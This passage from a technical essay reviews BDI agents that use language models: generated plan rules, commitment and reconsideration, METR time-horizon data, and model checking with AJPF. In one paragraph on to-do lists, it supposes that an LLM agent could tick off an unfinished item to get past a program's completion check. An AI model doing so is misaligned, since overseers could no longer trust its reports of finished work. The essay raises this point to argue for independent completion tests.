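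Some of the agents that got home did so inefficiently. On a grid with 25 squares, the agent using the reference rules, which also search at random, took 33 steps on average. DeepSeek's successful agents averaged 38 steps, Claude's 248 and GPT-4.1's 1,033.

One of the answers that Battistini reprints contains a more serious flaw. DeepSeek wrote a rule for when the agent is already home, and the rule's only step is `stop()`. This action is permitted, but according to the prompt it stops the agent itself, not just the current task. That does no harm in an experiment that ends when the agent gets home, but a hospital robot with such a rule would stop after delivering one sample and leave its other errands undone.

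The thesis also used a language model to score how similar the rules were to the reference rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash got the highest score, although its rules worked least often. Gemini 2.5 Flash also did the scoring, so the scores may be biased towards its own style.

### Revising a procedure after a bad outcome

A language model can also repair procedures that people have written. Ciortea and Cranefield tried this with a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, according to an abstract in the May 2026 *Programme* of EMAS, a workshop on engineering multi-agent systems. Their agent heats a home and wastes energy because someone has left a window tilted open. The agent describes what happened in ordinary language, and the language model evaluates the description and updates the agent's procedure. In 90 per cent of cases, the agent learned to check the window and close it before heating.

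In a second scenario, a person had opened the window to let a bird out. The agent learned to delay the heating without closing the window in 80 per cent of cases. When the heating was already on, it learned to turn the heating off and leave the window open in only 40 per cent. The abstract describes these experiments as preliminary and does not give the number of runs. The results suggest that repairing a procedure is harder when the model has to take someone else's purpose into account than when the purpose is obvious.

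### The Utah agent and its reusable plans

Lawton and colleagues at the University of Utah use a language model for most of the reasoning cycle. An ordinary program calls it in a fixed order and checks some of its output. The cycle has seven phases:

1. Perceive: the model extracts beliefs and a desire from the user's question.
2. Formalise: it turns the desire into an intention with a condition for completion.
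3. Deliberate: it looks for a suitable plan in the library and writes one if it finds none.
4. Execute: it carries out the steps, using web search, a command line and a file reader.
5. Verify: the program checks whether each step has done what it should.
6. Satisfy: the program checks whether the intention is complete. If not, the agent returns to phase 3 with the beliefs it has gathered.
7. Review: after every three intentions, the model decides which plans to keep, revise or delete, based on how often each has succeeded and failed.

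For the question about the marathon runner and the Moon, the plan has five steps: find Eliud Kipchoge's pace, find the distance, divide, round, and give the answer. The first two steps do not depend on each other, so the agent runs them at the same time. The plan stores the pace under the general name `denominator`.

Each step has the same kind of exact test as the whole task, such as "`ground_belief(denominator)` is known". The program applies this test and ignores the model's own report of whether the step succeeded. About 90 per cent of the tests have this simple form, because the prompt tells the model how the program will check them. For the rest, the model translates the test into the logic language Prolog or, as a last resort, judges for itself whether it is met. The Prolog check was rarely used, and the model often wrote Prolog that would not run.

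In one run without stored plans, the agent searched for the speed of light instead of Kipchoge's pace. The simple check accepts any number stored as `denominator`, so the error went through and the agent answered 0.000356. The correct answer, in thousands of hours, was 17.

### Three scores that are hard to compare

The GAIA scores that Lawton and colleagues report come from three runs with Qwen3-8B on the same 53 questions:

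| Run | Plans at the start | Attempts per question | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without stored plans | 0 | 1 | 5 (9.4%) |
| With stored plans | 52 | 1 | 5 (9.4%) |
| Several rounds with feedback | 0 | up to 3 | 7 (13.2%) |

In the run with several rounds, the agent got revised plans but also more attempts. Any agent whose answers vary will score higher with three attempts, even if it learns nothing between them.

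The feedback contributed little. The agent answered six questions correctly in the first round, before receiving any feedback. The second round added one correct answer and the third added none. The single run without stored plans, which was nearly the same test as the first round, produced five correct answers, so half of the apparent gain of two questions came before any feedback.

The comparison between the two single runs has a different problem, because the 52 stored plans came from the run with several rounds, in which the agent had worked on the same 53 questions and learned which of its answers were wrong. This should have helped the run with stored plans, but the score did not change. Lawton and colleagues suggest that the plans and the types of question overlapped too little. But the plans were written for these questions, so a fault in matching or executing them is at least as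 likely.

Reasoning did improve in individual cases. With a stored plan, the agent looked up the right quantities for the Kipchoge question and calculated 16.95. It lost the point only because it did not round to 17.

Lawton and colleagues report no score for Qwen3-8B without the BDI cycle, either alone or in a simple loop with the same tools. The score of about 30 per cent they cite for early GPT-4 agents comes from a different model with different tools. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the seven phases helped, did harm or made no difference. Lawton and colleagues propose comparisons that would isolate each part of the design, but none tests the same model in a simple loop.

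### Using BDI terms in a prompt

A much simpler method is to write the prompt in BDI terms and leave out the BDI program. In BDIPrompting, which Ciatto and colleagues cite as related work, Jang and colleagues give a language model the planning problem under the headings of beliefs, desires and intentions, aiming for more proactive plans that are easier to explain. This method needs no interpreter, but without one, nothing checks context conditions or holds the agent to its plan.

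Zuppiroli and colleagues prompted a language model with and without their formal vocabulary of BDI concepts and the relations between them. In a small sample, the vocabulary sometimes helped the model identify contradictions, but it did not consistently improve the results.

### Having an external checker accept the plan

Kambhampati and colleagues (2024) argue that language models cannot plan reliably by themselves and should only propose plans. In their design, LLM-Modulo, a separate program checks each plan and sends any criticism back to the model, which tries again. The agent acts only on a plan that has passed. Part of their evidence, as Battistini reports, is that GPT-4 solved 34 per cent of block-stacking problems after seeing one example, but only 4 per cent when the testers replaced the familiar names with arbitrary ones. GPT-4 is an old model, but the finding fits the failures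 on the grid when the prompt contained only names.

For a BDI agent, the hard part is building the checker. To establish in advance that a courtyard rule will get the sample to the laboratory, a program needs a description of the preconditions and effects of `go` and `hand_over`. AgentSpeak does not include one, and one reason for using a language model was to avoid writing it. With a partial description, a checker could still reject some bad rules, such as one that hands over a sample before the robot has reached the laboratory.

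Lawton and colleagues describe their own checks as an instance of LLM-Modulo, applied to each step. But their program checks a step after the agent has carried it out. That works for a web search, which the agent can repeat, but not for a robot that has already given the sample to the wrong person. Battistini suggests that a BDI interpreter could act as the checker by reporting which steps failed. The interpreter would also detect failures only by running the plan, so it would need a simulation to catch a harmful step before the agent carries it out.

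### Generating every plan in advance

Formal methods can remove the language model altogether. In *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)*, Léveillé presents ATLantis, a tool that writes AgentSpeak rules before the agent starts. Its user describes the environment, the agents and their possible actions in a formal language, and states each goal in alternating-time temporal logic. A typical formula is

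$$\langle\langle A \rangle\rangle\, F\, \varphi$$

which is true if the group of agents A has a strategy that eventually makes φ true, whatever all the other agents do. A model checker, a program that searches the possible runs of a system, determines whether the formula holds and returns a strategy if it does. ATLantis turns the strategy into the steps of a plan rule.

Léveillé's example is a game on a grid of four rows and three columns, in which two agents start in random positions and have to mine a treasure together. Each agent can see only along its own row and column, so it may be unsure of its own position and its partner's. ATLantis generates a separate rule for every state of knowledge. The rows an agent might be in can be any non-empty set of the four, which gives 15 possibilities, and the columns any non-empty set of the three, which gives 7. That makes 15 × 7 = 105 states of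 knowledge about one agent's position and 105² = 11,025 about both. ATLantis generated the 11,025 rules for one agent in just under five minutes.

Exactly one rule applies in any state of knowledge, so the agent never has to choose between rules. After each observation, the agent drops all its intentions, selects the rule for what it now knows, and carries out the first step. In Léveillé's demonstration, the agents eventually mine the treasure, but along the way one rule makes an agent try to move past the edge of the grid, which leaves it on the same square. The formula requires the agents to succeed eventually, so a strategy with a wasted move still satisfies it.

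The rules are only as good as the description of the environment, which must be complete and give every action a single certain outcome. A hospital corridor cannot be described this way. The number of rules also grows exponentially, and a third agent on the same small grid would bring the number of states of knowledge to 105³, or more than a million. A language model needs no such description and writes a handful of rules with variables, but there is no guarantee that any of them will work.

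### Delay, a growing library and untested rules

Generated rules allow an agent to attempt goals for which nobody has written a plan. On the grid, the agent got home using such rules and would have done nothing without them. The clearest drawback is delay. In Battistini's trials, the model took 1.5 seconds on average to answer and 6.1 seconds at most, and a request can also fail if the network does. Ciatto and colleagues recommend suspending only the intention that needs the rule, so that the hospital robot could still react to a low battery while it waited for a route. The interpreter also checks the new rule's context condition before using it, so the robot can reject a rule that is out of date, provided that the condition covers what has changed.

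Another drawback, Ciatto and colleagues warn, is that stored rules can bloat the library and conflict with the original ones. The prototype doesn't limit the number of rules, although a new rule overwrites an older one with the same trigger and context condition. Several of the rules Battistini reprints have no context condition. If a model wrote such a rule for deliveries, the rule would be applicable to every later delivery and would compete with the hand-written corridor rule even when the corridor was clear.

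The usual form of a plan library makes such conflicts harder to find. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (2026) criticises existing BDI platforms because their libraries are mostly flat collections that don't separate the rules for one goal from the rest. A programmer may remember which rules belong together, but nobody has that knowledge of rules a model wrote while the agent was running. As the Utah agent's library grows, each search for a plan also takes more computation, because the prompt contains the whole library.

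AmI HMAS, another system presented at EMAS, has a language model write procedures for smart homes and offices, stores them for reuse, and lets agents in different buildings exchange them. Sharing a procedure can save other agents a call to the model, but it can also spread a flawed one.

The prototype's only test of a new rule is to use it. The system deletes the rule if any step fails and stops monitoring it if every step succeeds. Battistini notes that a rule can succeed in this sense without achieving its goal. A rule that hands the sample to the wrong department would pass, because every movement and the handover succeeded. The system would also delete a good courtyard rule the first time the robot found the door locked. The decision trees that Singh and colleagues used to learn context conditions would suit this case better, since they could learn that the route works by day and fails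 at night. They would need a reliable signal of whether the delivery succeeded, and the robot would have to try the rule more than once.

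## Intentions: whether the agent stays committed, and when it should give up

The hospital robot can want both to deliver sample 17 and to charge its battery, even when it cannot do both. An intention is a goal the robot has committed to, not just the goal it wants more. *Intention is choice with commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) expressed Bratman's account of intention in formal logic. An intention sets the agent a problem, so a robot that intends to deliver the sample has to find a route. An intention also rules out others that conflict with it. Someone with one egg may want both a boiled egg and an omelette, but cannot sensibly intend to make both. The agent also checks whether its attempts succeed, and tries again if they fail.

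Their theory centers on the persistent goal. An agent has a persistent goal that p if it believes p is false now, wants p to be true later, and will keep wanting this until it believes that p is true or can never be true. Cohen and Levesque also allow a goal to depend on a reason q, so that the agent may drop the goal once it stops believing q. For the robot, p might be "sample 17 is in the laboratory" and q might be "the doctor still needs the result".

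All of these conditions concern the agent's beliefs. If the robot wrongly believes it has handed over the sample, it will stop trying, and this is correct behaviour under the definition.

### Three rules for dropping an intention

In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) distinguished agents by when they drop an intention. The table applies the paper's three types of commitment to the robot's delivery.

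| Commitment | The robot drops the delivery when | The laboratory closes for good | The ward cancels the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | it believes it has delivered the sample | keeps trying | keeps trying |
| Single-minded | it believes this, or no longer believes delivery is possible | gives up | keeps trying |
| Open-minded | either of these, or it no longer wants to deliver the sample | gives up | gives up |

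A basic AgentSpeak interpreter implements none of these rules. It keeps an intention until all the steps are done, or until one fails and no other plan applies. The agent is therefore committed to a plan and does not separately check the goal. If a technician fits a full battery while the robot is driving to its charger, the robot still completes the trip.

Jason programmers can add the missing conditions themselves with a command that drops a goal:

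```
+cancelled(S)
   <- .drop_desire(delivered(S)).

+closed(laboratory)
   <- .drop_desire(delivered(_)).
```

With these rules, the robot gives up when the ward cancels or the laboratory closes. Each rule covers one cause that a programmer foresaw, and it applies only if the robot receives the news as a belief.

### Bold and cautious agents

An agent that reconsiders its intentions too often wastes time, but if it does so too rarely, it pursues goals that no longer make sense. Kinny and Georgeff measured this trade-off in 1991 in a simplified version of TileWorld, the grid on which holes appear and disappear. They compared bold agents, which finished a plan before reconsidering it, with cautious agents, which reconsidered at every opportunity. The bold agents did better in slowly changing worlds, where the cautious ones spent time on deliberation that changed nothing. When the world changed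 quickly, the cautious agents did better because they noticed when a hole had vanished or a better one had appeared. The results also depended on how much the agent could see and how reliably its actions worked.

Suppose the robot's delivery takes 20 moves of 10 seconds each, and reconsidering takes one second. A cautious robot that reconsiders before every move adds 20 seconds to a normal delivery. A bold robot never reconsiders, so if the ward cancels at a random moment, it wastes 100 seconds on average. Caution therefore saves time overall only if the ward cancels more than about one delivery in five. If reconsidering took 10 seconds, caution would not save time however often the ward cancelled.

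An ideal robot would deliberate only when doing so would change its intentions. It usually has to deliberate to find out whether it would, so designers look for signs that take little computation to check, such as a cancellation message.

### A trained policy that decides again at every step

A reinforcement learner looks up the best action in every new situation, so it is as cautious as an agent can be. Each lookup takes almost no computation, because the heavy computation happened during training. Bratman's argument that commitment saves deliberation time therefore has little force for a trained policy.

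The policy may still look committed, because moving towards the laboratory may have the highest value at every point while the robot is carrying the sample. The robot abandons the delivery when it reaches a state where another action has a higher value, for example because the battery is low. If the state does not include whether the ward has cancelled, a cancellation has no effect, and the robot behaves like a blindly committed agent.

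Only the learned values enforce this. If the laboratory and the charger have nearly equal values, and a noisy sensor keeps moving the battery reading above and below a threshold, the robot may turn back and forth between the two without reaching either. A stored intention would prevent this, and a soft plan provides one because the BDI interpreter holds the goal while the policy chooses the moves.

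### An LLM agent with a to-do list in a file

Many LLM agents, especially those that write software, keep a to-do list in a file. The model writes the items, rereads them as it works, and ticks them off. The list remains available when the record of the work outgrows the context window, the amount of text the model can process at once. Each item also prompts the model to work out how to do it. The list therefore fills two of the roles of an intention, which are to persist and to set the agent problems to solve.

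But the model can also reword an item, delete it, or work on something that is not on the list, so it can drop a goal in any output. A surrounding program could refuse to stop while any item is open, but the model could get past this check by ticking an unfinished item. To enforce the commitment, the program needs its own test of whether the task is complete, like the completion conditions in the Utah agent.

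A to-do list also does not filter out conflicting goals. *Towards an Intention Abstraction Layer for Autonomous Industrial Systems* (Markaj, Höfer and Gehlhoff, 2026) adds such a filter for factories in which several autonomous systems share resources. A language model translates each system's stated goal into a formal structure, and ordinary code compares it with the other active intentions in a shared store. In their demonstration, a production scheduler intends to run a batch from 14:00 to 16:00 that needs about 92 per cent of peak electrical load, while an energy manager intends to keep the load below 80 per cent from 13:00 to 17:00. The program reports the conflict before the batch starts and suggests running the batch after 17:00 or reducing its demand.

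Markaj and colleagues also want to prevent "stale intent", where a system keeps pursuing an objective after someone has cancelled the order behind it. Their store allows intentions to be updated or retired, but the demonstration includes no case of this. The program only advises, and the agent or a person decides whether to follow the advice. The demonstration used one prepared conflict in a simulated plant, so it cannot show how many real conflicts the program would miss.

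### A BDI agent whose plan a language model wrote

A BDI interpreter enforces a plan rule written by a language model just as it enforces a hand-written one, so whether the agent gives up at the right time depends on what the model wrote. In the grid example, the agent looks for its home with a rule that makes one move and then pursues the same goal again. The rule has no condition for giving up and the interpreter does not add one, so the agent would search forever if the home did not exist.

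Writing rules on demand can also keep an agent from giving up. It would have stopped when it had no rule to follow, but now it can write one and try again. If the goal is impossible, the agent could keep writing new rules unless a programmer sets a limit.

Lawton and colleagues limit their agent to a fixed number of planning cycles, which the program enforces whatever the language model writes. But the limit is the same whether the question is impossible or the agent has nearly answered it, so the agent is blindly committed up to that limit.

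### The argument from compounding errors

Lawton and colleagues say that language models forget their commitments in long tasks, and justify their design partly by a calculation. Their argument has the following steps:

1. Suppose a language model performs each step of a task correctly with probability 0.9.
2. The chance is the same at every step, whatever happened at the others.
3. A single wrong step ruins the task.
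4. A task of 30 steps therefore succeeds with probability 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent.
5. Larger models do not solve the problem, because it comes from working with a limited text record instead of stored beliefs and commitments that a program can check.
6. Agents with long tasks therefore need an external structure, such as a BDI program, to catch and correct errors.

The arithmetic is correct, but 0.9 is an example, not a measurement. With a reliability of 0.99 per step, the same task succeeds 74 per cent of the time, and with 0.999 it succeeds 97 per cent. A better model could therefore succeed much more often without any external structure.

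The assumption that errors are independent conflicts with data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent based on GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, attempted tasks that take skilled people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times, so if every task had an even chance of success on each run, the agent would succeed every time on only one task in 64.

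Failures therefore cluster in particular tasks, so a model can complete more long tasks than it would if failures were spread evenly. Suppose it makes no mistakes on half of its tasks and is right 80 per cent of the time per step on the other half. Its average reliability is 90 per cent per step, and it completes about 50 per cent of 30-step tasks. If every step had an independent 90 per cent chance of success, it would complete about 4 per cent.

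The assumption that agents never recover is also too strong. Suppose an agent has a 90 per cent chance of success at each step, notices nine out of ten of its errors, and retries those steps once with the same chance of success. Its reliability per step rises to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.981, and its chance of completing 30 steps rises to 56 per cent. METR's 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growing length of tasks that models can complete mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

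### Tasks of up to 27 hours

METR measures this length as a time horizon, the human working time of tasks that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and fits a curve to each model's success rate against those times. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. If errors are independent, the model cannot recover from them, and each step has a 0.9 chance of success, the chance of completing a task falls below half by the seventh step. If ten minutes of human work count as one step, 27 hours contain 162 steps, and under the same assumptions a model would need a reliability of about 99.6 per cent per step to complete them half the time.

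The time a task takes a human is only a rough measure of the number of chances to go wrong. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and 228 tasks. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily with length. A constant risk of error per minute of work would not produce this pattern.

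The exact horizons are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the same measurements and found that a systematic error as large as the variation between human testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours, and even 12 hours is far longer than the compounding argument allows.

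The figure of 27 hours comes from tasks with checkable answers, most of them in software. When a program fails a test, the agent learns that it made a mistake, so tests partly fill the role that Lawton and colleagues want a BDI program to fill. METR has also run models inside coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex, which do more than a bare loop around the model. The result shows that models can do long tasks without a BDI interpreter, though they may still need other outside support.

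Models do less well where nobody can easily check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six current models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds that estimates based on METR's measurements are 33 times the length of task that models complete inside OpenAI 80 per cent of the time.

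A success rate of one in two is also far too low for a hospital. METR does not report horizons at 99 per cent, because measuring them would take many more tasks. If the risk of failure were constant over time, a horizon of 27 hours at 50 per cent would correspond to only about 23 minutes at 99 per cent. In practice the risk is not constant, but the calculation shows why catching errors still matters for capable models.

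An intention structure may not be the best way to catch them. The causes of failure that Lawton and colleagues list for their own agent include poor web search and tool use, wrong calculations, and badly formatted answers. They list no case in which the agent abandoned its goal. Two other causes came from the added structure itself. A step would sometimes store its result under an unexpected name, so the program rejected it or later steps waited for a value that never arrived.

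### Agents that do not recognise impossible tasks

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, October 2026) found the opposite problem, agents that fail to give up. The study gave language models 50 planning tasks described in ordinary English, including stacking blocks, transporting packages, assigning network traffic to servers and allocating hospital beds. A program then used a formal model of each task, which the language models could not see, to check whether every action was possible and whether the plan reached the goal. Ten of the 50 tasks had no solution.

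In the 1,200 offline episodes, the language model had to return a complete plan or state that none existed. In the 600 online episodes, it acted as an agent, with some tools for inspecting the situation and others for changing it. An impossible action, such as placing a patient in an occupied bed, ended the episode.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite on 40 solvable tasks. GPT-4o did best both offline and online, solving 78 per cent and 40 per cent of the tasks respectively. With so few tasks, the margins of error are wide, from 65 to 90 per cent offline and from 25 to 55 per cent online.

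The online tasks were no harder in principle, because an agent could get the full description with four calls, make a complete plan and carry it out within the call limit. Most agents did not do this. On average they took 5.8 actions per episode and inspected the current state only 0.5 times, although their instructions advised them to check it when unsure. About two thirds of the online episodes on solvable tasks ended with an impossible action. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compare these agents to Kinny and Georgeff's bold agents, which carry out their plans without reconsidering them.

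The agents were even worse at recognising impossible tasks, doing so in only 32 of 360 episodes (9 per cent), and 13 of those came from one task in which a robot could never pick up a ball. In 1,440 episodes on solvable tasks, they wrongly declared a task impossible just once. These agents hardly ever gave up a goal, even when they should have, whereas Lawton and colleagues worry that language models abandon their commitments. The online results partly reflect the test's rules, since most failed attempts at impossible tasks ended when the agent tried an impossible action, before it might have reconsidered.

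Using a second call to the same model as a critic did not help. The critic had the same record as the agent and could not inspect the situation directly. It prevented hardly any impossible actions and used up some of the limited calls. With a critic, 15 per cent of episodes on solvable tasks ran out of calls, compared with 0.6 per cent without one.

All four models date from 2024 or early 2025. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose models without training in long reasoning because the prompting methods they were testing were designed for such models. Current leading models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, are several generations newer, and the study's success rates are little evidence of how they would perform. The paper cites an earlier test in which o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024, recognised 27 per cent of unsolvable block-stacking problems. It also cites a 2025 benchmark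 in which training for reasoning made models worse at declining unanswerable questions. A better planner may therefore still fail to recognise when no plan exists, and only a test of current models on unsolvable tasks could show whether this remains a problem.

The study found that success varied more between models than between prompting methods, but it tested no hybrids, and the prompting methods only rearranged calls to the same model. The finding does not show that a BDI interpreter would be useless, because an interpreter is a separate program that can refuse to run a rule. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend a program that blocks impossible actions before the agent performs them. An AgentSpeak interpreter does only part of this, because it does not recheck a rule's context condition before each step.

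A hybrid could also inherit the failure to recognise impossible tasks. A BDI agent with a fixed library would give up on all ten unsolvable tasks once its rules had failed, as long as none of the rules repeated forever. It would also give up on solvable tasks that nobody had written a rule for. If a language model writes rules whenever the library has none, the agent can solve more tasks, but a missing rule no longer makes it stop. The designer then needs another way to decide when the agent should give up, such as proving that no plan exists, limiting the number of attempts, or asking a person.

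### Commitment when the world changes quickly

A designer can attach such a test to an explicit intention. Ward staff can cancel a delivery by name, another robot can find out that this one intends to use the lift, and a program can enforce a deadline without interpreting the language model's text. A to-do list allows some of this, but its contents depend on what the model writes next.

The drawback is that the agent may continue with a plan that no longer makes sense until its reconsideration rule takes effect. Language models worsen this problem because they deliberate slowly. Suppose the hospital robot consulted a model before each of its 20 moves. At the average reply time in Battistini's trials, this caution would be worthwhile only if the ward cancelled more than about one delivery in four, and at the longest reply time, more than about three in four. Slow replies therefore favour boldness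 in a hybrid that uses a language model for every reconsideration, even in fast-changing worlds where Kinny and Georgeff found that caution worked better.

If the situation changes again before the language model replies, the reply may be out of date, and consulting the model more often only adds delay. The robot needs faster components for such changes. A trained policy can steer round a trolley in a fraction of a second, and a plan rule can drop the delivery within a few reasoning cycles of a cancellation. The designer can reserve the language model for the rarer cases in which no rule applies. The robot then reacts quickly only to changes that the designer included in the policy's state or in a plan rule. After any other change, it carries on with its intention until a step fails or the plan ends.

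## Predictability: what can still be guaranteed about behaviour

People who share a building with the hospital robot want to know in advance what it will do. The robot can be predictable in three senses. It is repeatable if it always takes the same action in the same situation. It is bounded if its behaviour always stays within limits stated beforehand, such as never entering the laboratory during an alarm. It is forecastable if a nurse can tell what it will do next.

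### Repeatable, bounded and forecastable robots

A trained policy that always takes the highest-valued action will make the same choice whenever it is in the same situation. But nobody can work out from its thousands of network weights which way the agent will turn when it meets a trolley, and nothing in those weights guarantees that it will stay out of the laboratory.

A BDI program that picks at random between the corridor and the lift is not repeatable, and a nurse cannot predict its route. Its behaviour is still bounded, because its plan library contains only those two routes.

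Suppose instead that an LLM agent has taken the corridor on all of its last 200 errands, consulting the map first on only some of them. The nurse can forecast the next route with some confidence, but nothing restricts the agent to the corridor. With no exceptions in 200 errands, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the exception rate is still about 1.5 per cent.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures whether an LLM agent succeeds or fails in the same way on repeated attempts (outcome consistency), whether it takes similar actions along the way (trajectory consistency), and how much the cost varies. A robot that always delivers but keeps changing its route has outcome consistency but not trajectory consistency. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) reports substantial variation between runs on identical inputs, which arises because language models sample their output at random.

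Repeatability alone is a weak assurance. Repeatable behaviour can still be unsafe, as when a robot drives into the laboratory during every alarm, and a real environment such as a hospital corridor is hardly ever in the same state twice. Most attempts at guarantees therefore aim to bound what an agent can do.

### Model checking a BDI program

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, searched all possible runs of agents written in Gwendolen, a BDI language much like AgentSpeak, for violations of stated properties. Their model checker, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), runs the agent on a special Java virtual machine. Wherever the program could continue in more than one way, the machine saves the program's state, tries one continuation, and later returns to try the others. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy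 in Hazardous Environments* (2026) cites as advantages that AJPF checks the code the agent will actually run and does so beforehand, so it doesn't slow the agent down.

A property for AJPF is a formula about the agent's data and actions over time. The main building blocks are:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| **B**ᵣ f | f follows from robot r's belief base |
| **G**ᵣ f | r has the goal f |
| **I**ᵣ f | r has the goal f and has selected a plan for it |
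| **A**ᵣ f | the last action that changed the environment was r doing f |
| □ | at every moment from now on |
| ◇ | at some moment, now or later |

One of the examples that Dennis and colleagues checked concerns a robot, s, that searches rubble for a survivor:

$$\Box\,(\mathbf{B}_s\,\text{can\_leave} \Rightarrow (\mathbf{B}_s\,\text{found} \vee \mathbf{B}_s\,\text{area\_empty}))$$

Whenever the robot believes it can leave, it must also believe either that it has found the person or that the area is empty. The hospital's alarm rule could take a similar form:

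$$\Box\,(\mathbf{A}_r\,\text{go(laboratory)} \Rightarrow \neg\,\mathbf{B}_r\,\text{alarm})$$

This formula is slightly too strict. If an alarm starts just after the robot enters the laboratory, going there is still its last action, so the checker reports a violation even though the decision was sound. The programmer could instead have the robot record whether it believed there was an alarm when it left for the laboratory, and check that record.

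Beliefs about alarms and corridors come from sensors, which are outside the program, so the checker has to supply them. After each action, Dennis and colleagues' test environment picks a new set of percepts at random, and AJPF explores every set the environment could have picked. With one belief about the alarm and one about the corridor, there are four combinations after every action.

Suppose the programmer tries to enforce the alarm rule by adding `not alarm` to the context condition of the corridor rule. The checker would find a run that breaks it. There is no alarm when the interpreter picks the rule, the robot drives down the corridor, an alarm starts, and the robot carries on into the laboratory, because the interpreter doesn't test the condition again. A better version tests for an alarm at the door:

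```
+!delivered(S) : holding(S) & not blocked(main_corridor)
   <- go(main_corridor); !entered(laboratory); hand_over(S).

+!entered(laboratory) : not alarm
   <- go(laboratory).

+!entered(laboratory) : alarm
   <- wait(10); !entered(laboratory).
```

This version satisfies the rule as long as no other intention runs between the test and the move. It also relies on Dennis and colleagues' simplifying assumption that reasoning takes no time and percepts change only when the agent acts. On a real robot, an alarm could start in the fraction of a second between the test and the move.

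Exhaustive search can find mistakes that testing misses. Dennis and colleagues used it to check a satellite control program that had already been tested in simulation and on a physical rig. They found gaps where information changed quickly, for example when a thruster was reported broken after the satellite had aborted its manoeuvre, and wrote extra plans for these cases.

### Why the cost grows

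With n yes-or-no percepts there are 2ⁿ combinations after every action, so ten percepts give 1,024. Many of them lead to a state that the checker has already explored, which keeps the search well below the theoretical maximum, but it still grows quickly. Dennis and colleagues obtained these figures for one satellite:

| Thrusters that could fail | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 10 seconds |
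| One | 2,890 | 7 minutes |
| Three | 16,609 | 1 hour 19 minutes |

The three rows involve different properties, so they are only a rough guide to the rate of growth. The times come from a laptop of the period. The property itself can also become too large. In the one-thruster case, the team wanted to prove that the satellite would reach its position provided every broken thruster could be repaired. Stating this assumption for all three thrusters made the formula's internal representation too large to build in a reasonable time, so they let only one thruster fail, and the proof does not cover failures of the other two.

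### A proof about decisions, given the beliefs

AJPF can prove that the robot never decides to enter the laboratory while it believes there is an alarm, but not that the robot is never there during an alarm, since it may not have heard the alarm. Dennis and colleagues chose this limit because a proof about the physical world needs a model of that world, and assumptions hidden in the model's code are easy to overlook.

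One approach is to prove properties of the agent's beliefs first, then add assumptions about the world as explicit statements. For a search robot on a grid of nine squares, AJPF proved that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. Concluding that it will find the person requires assuming that its sensors are accurate, that its motors take it where it believes it is, and that the person stays still. Without the last assumption the proof fails, because the robot and the person could keep missing each other.

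*A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) applies this division of labour to a whole robot. Each component has a contract, and AJPF checks the guarantees in the BDI agent's contract as properties of the agent.

### Guarantees that survive a learned component

The model checker AJPF can verify an agent without modelling how its camera works, because it tries everything the camera could report. Likewise, if a property holds whatever a learned component returns, it holds however badly that component was trained.

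A classifier that only supplies beliefs therefore leaves the proof intact, provided that the checker tried all the beliefs it can produce. More importantly, the proof doesn't show that those beliefs are true. If an alarm is sounding on one arrival in 100 and the classifier misses one alarm in 20, the robot will enter the laboratory during an alarm about once in 2,000 deliveries without violating the property. In a design like NatBDI, where a language model also evaluates whether context conditions hold, the checker would have to treat those results as arbitrary too, and `not alarm` could no longer be relied on to keep the robot out, even when the classifier detected the alarm.

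Goals from a language model can be treated the same way, as messages that may arrive at any moment. Dennis and colleagues treated messages between satellites this way, but they included only messages that the other satellites' programs could send, so their results do not cover corrupted or malicious ones.

When a learned component chooses among verified plans, the agent keeps every property that all the plans share. If the corridor route and the lift route both end with `!entered(laboratory)`, the robot follows the alarm rule whichever route the component picks. But this does not guarantee that the delivery succeeds. If a failed delivery restarts from the beginning and the component always picks the blocked corridor, the sample never arrives.

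Probabilistic model checkers can calculate how likely an agent is to satisfy a property. They represent the agent and its surroundings as a Markov decision process, in which a strategy settles the choices left open. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) distinguishes verifying that a property holds from synthesis, which looks for a strategy that makes it hold. Suppose a learned component chooses between two routes for a hospital robot, and the corridor route works 95 per cent of the time and the lift route 60 per cent, regardless of what the robot knows when it chooses. The minimum probability of success over all strategies is then 60 per cent and the maximum is 95 per cent. The hospital can count on 60 per cent without testing the learned component, but anything higher requires evidence about how that component chooses.

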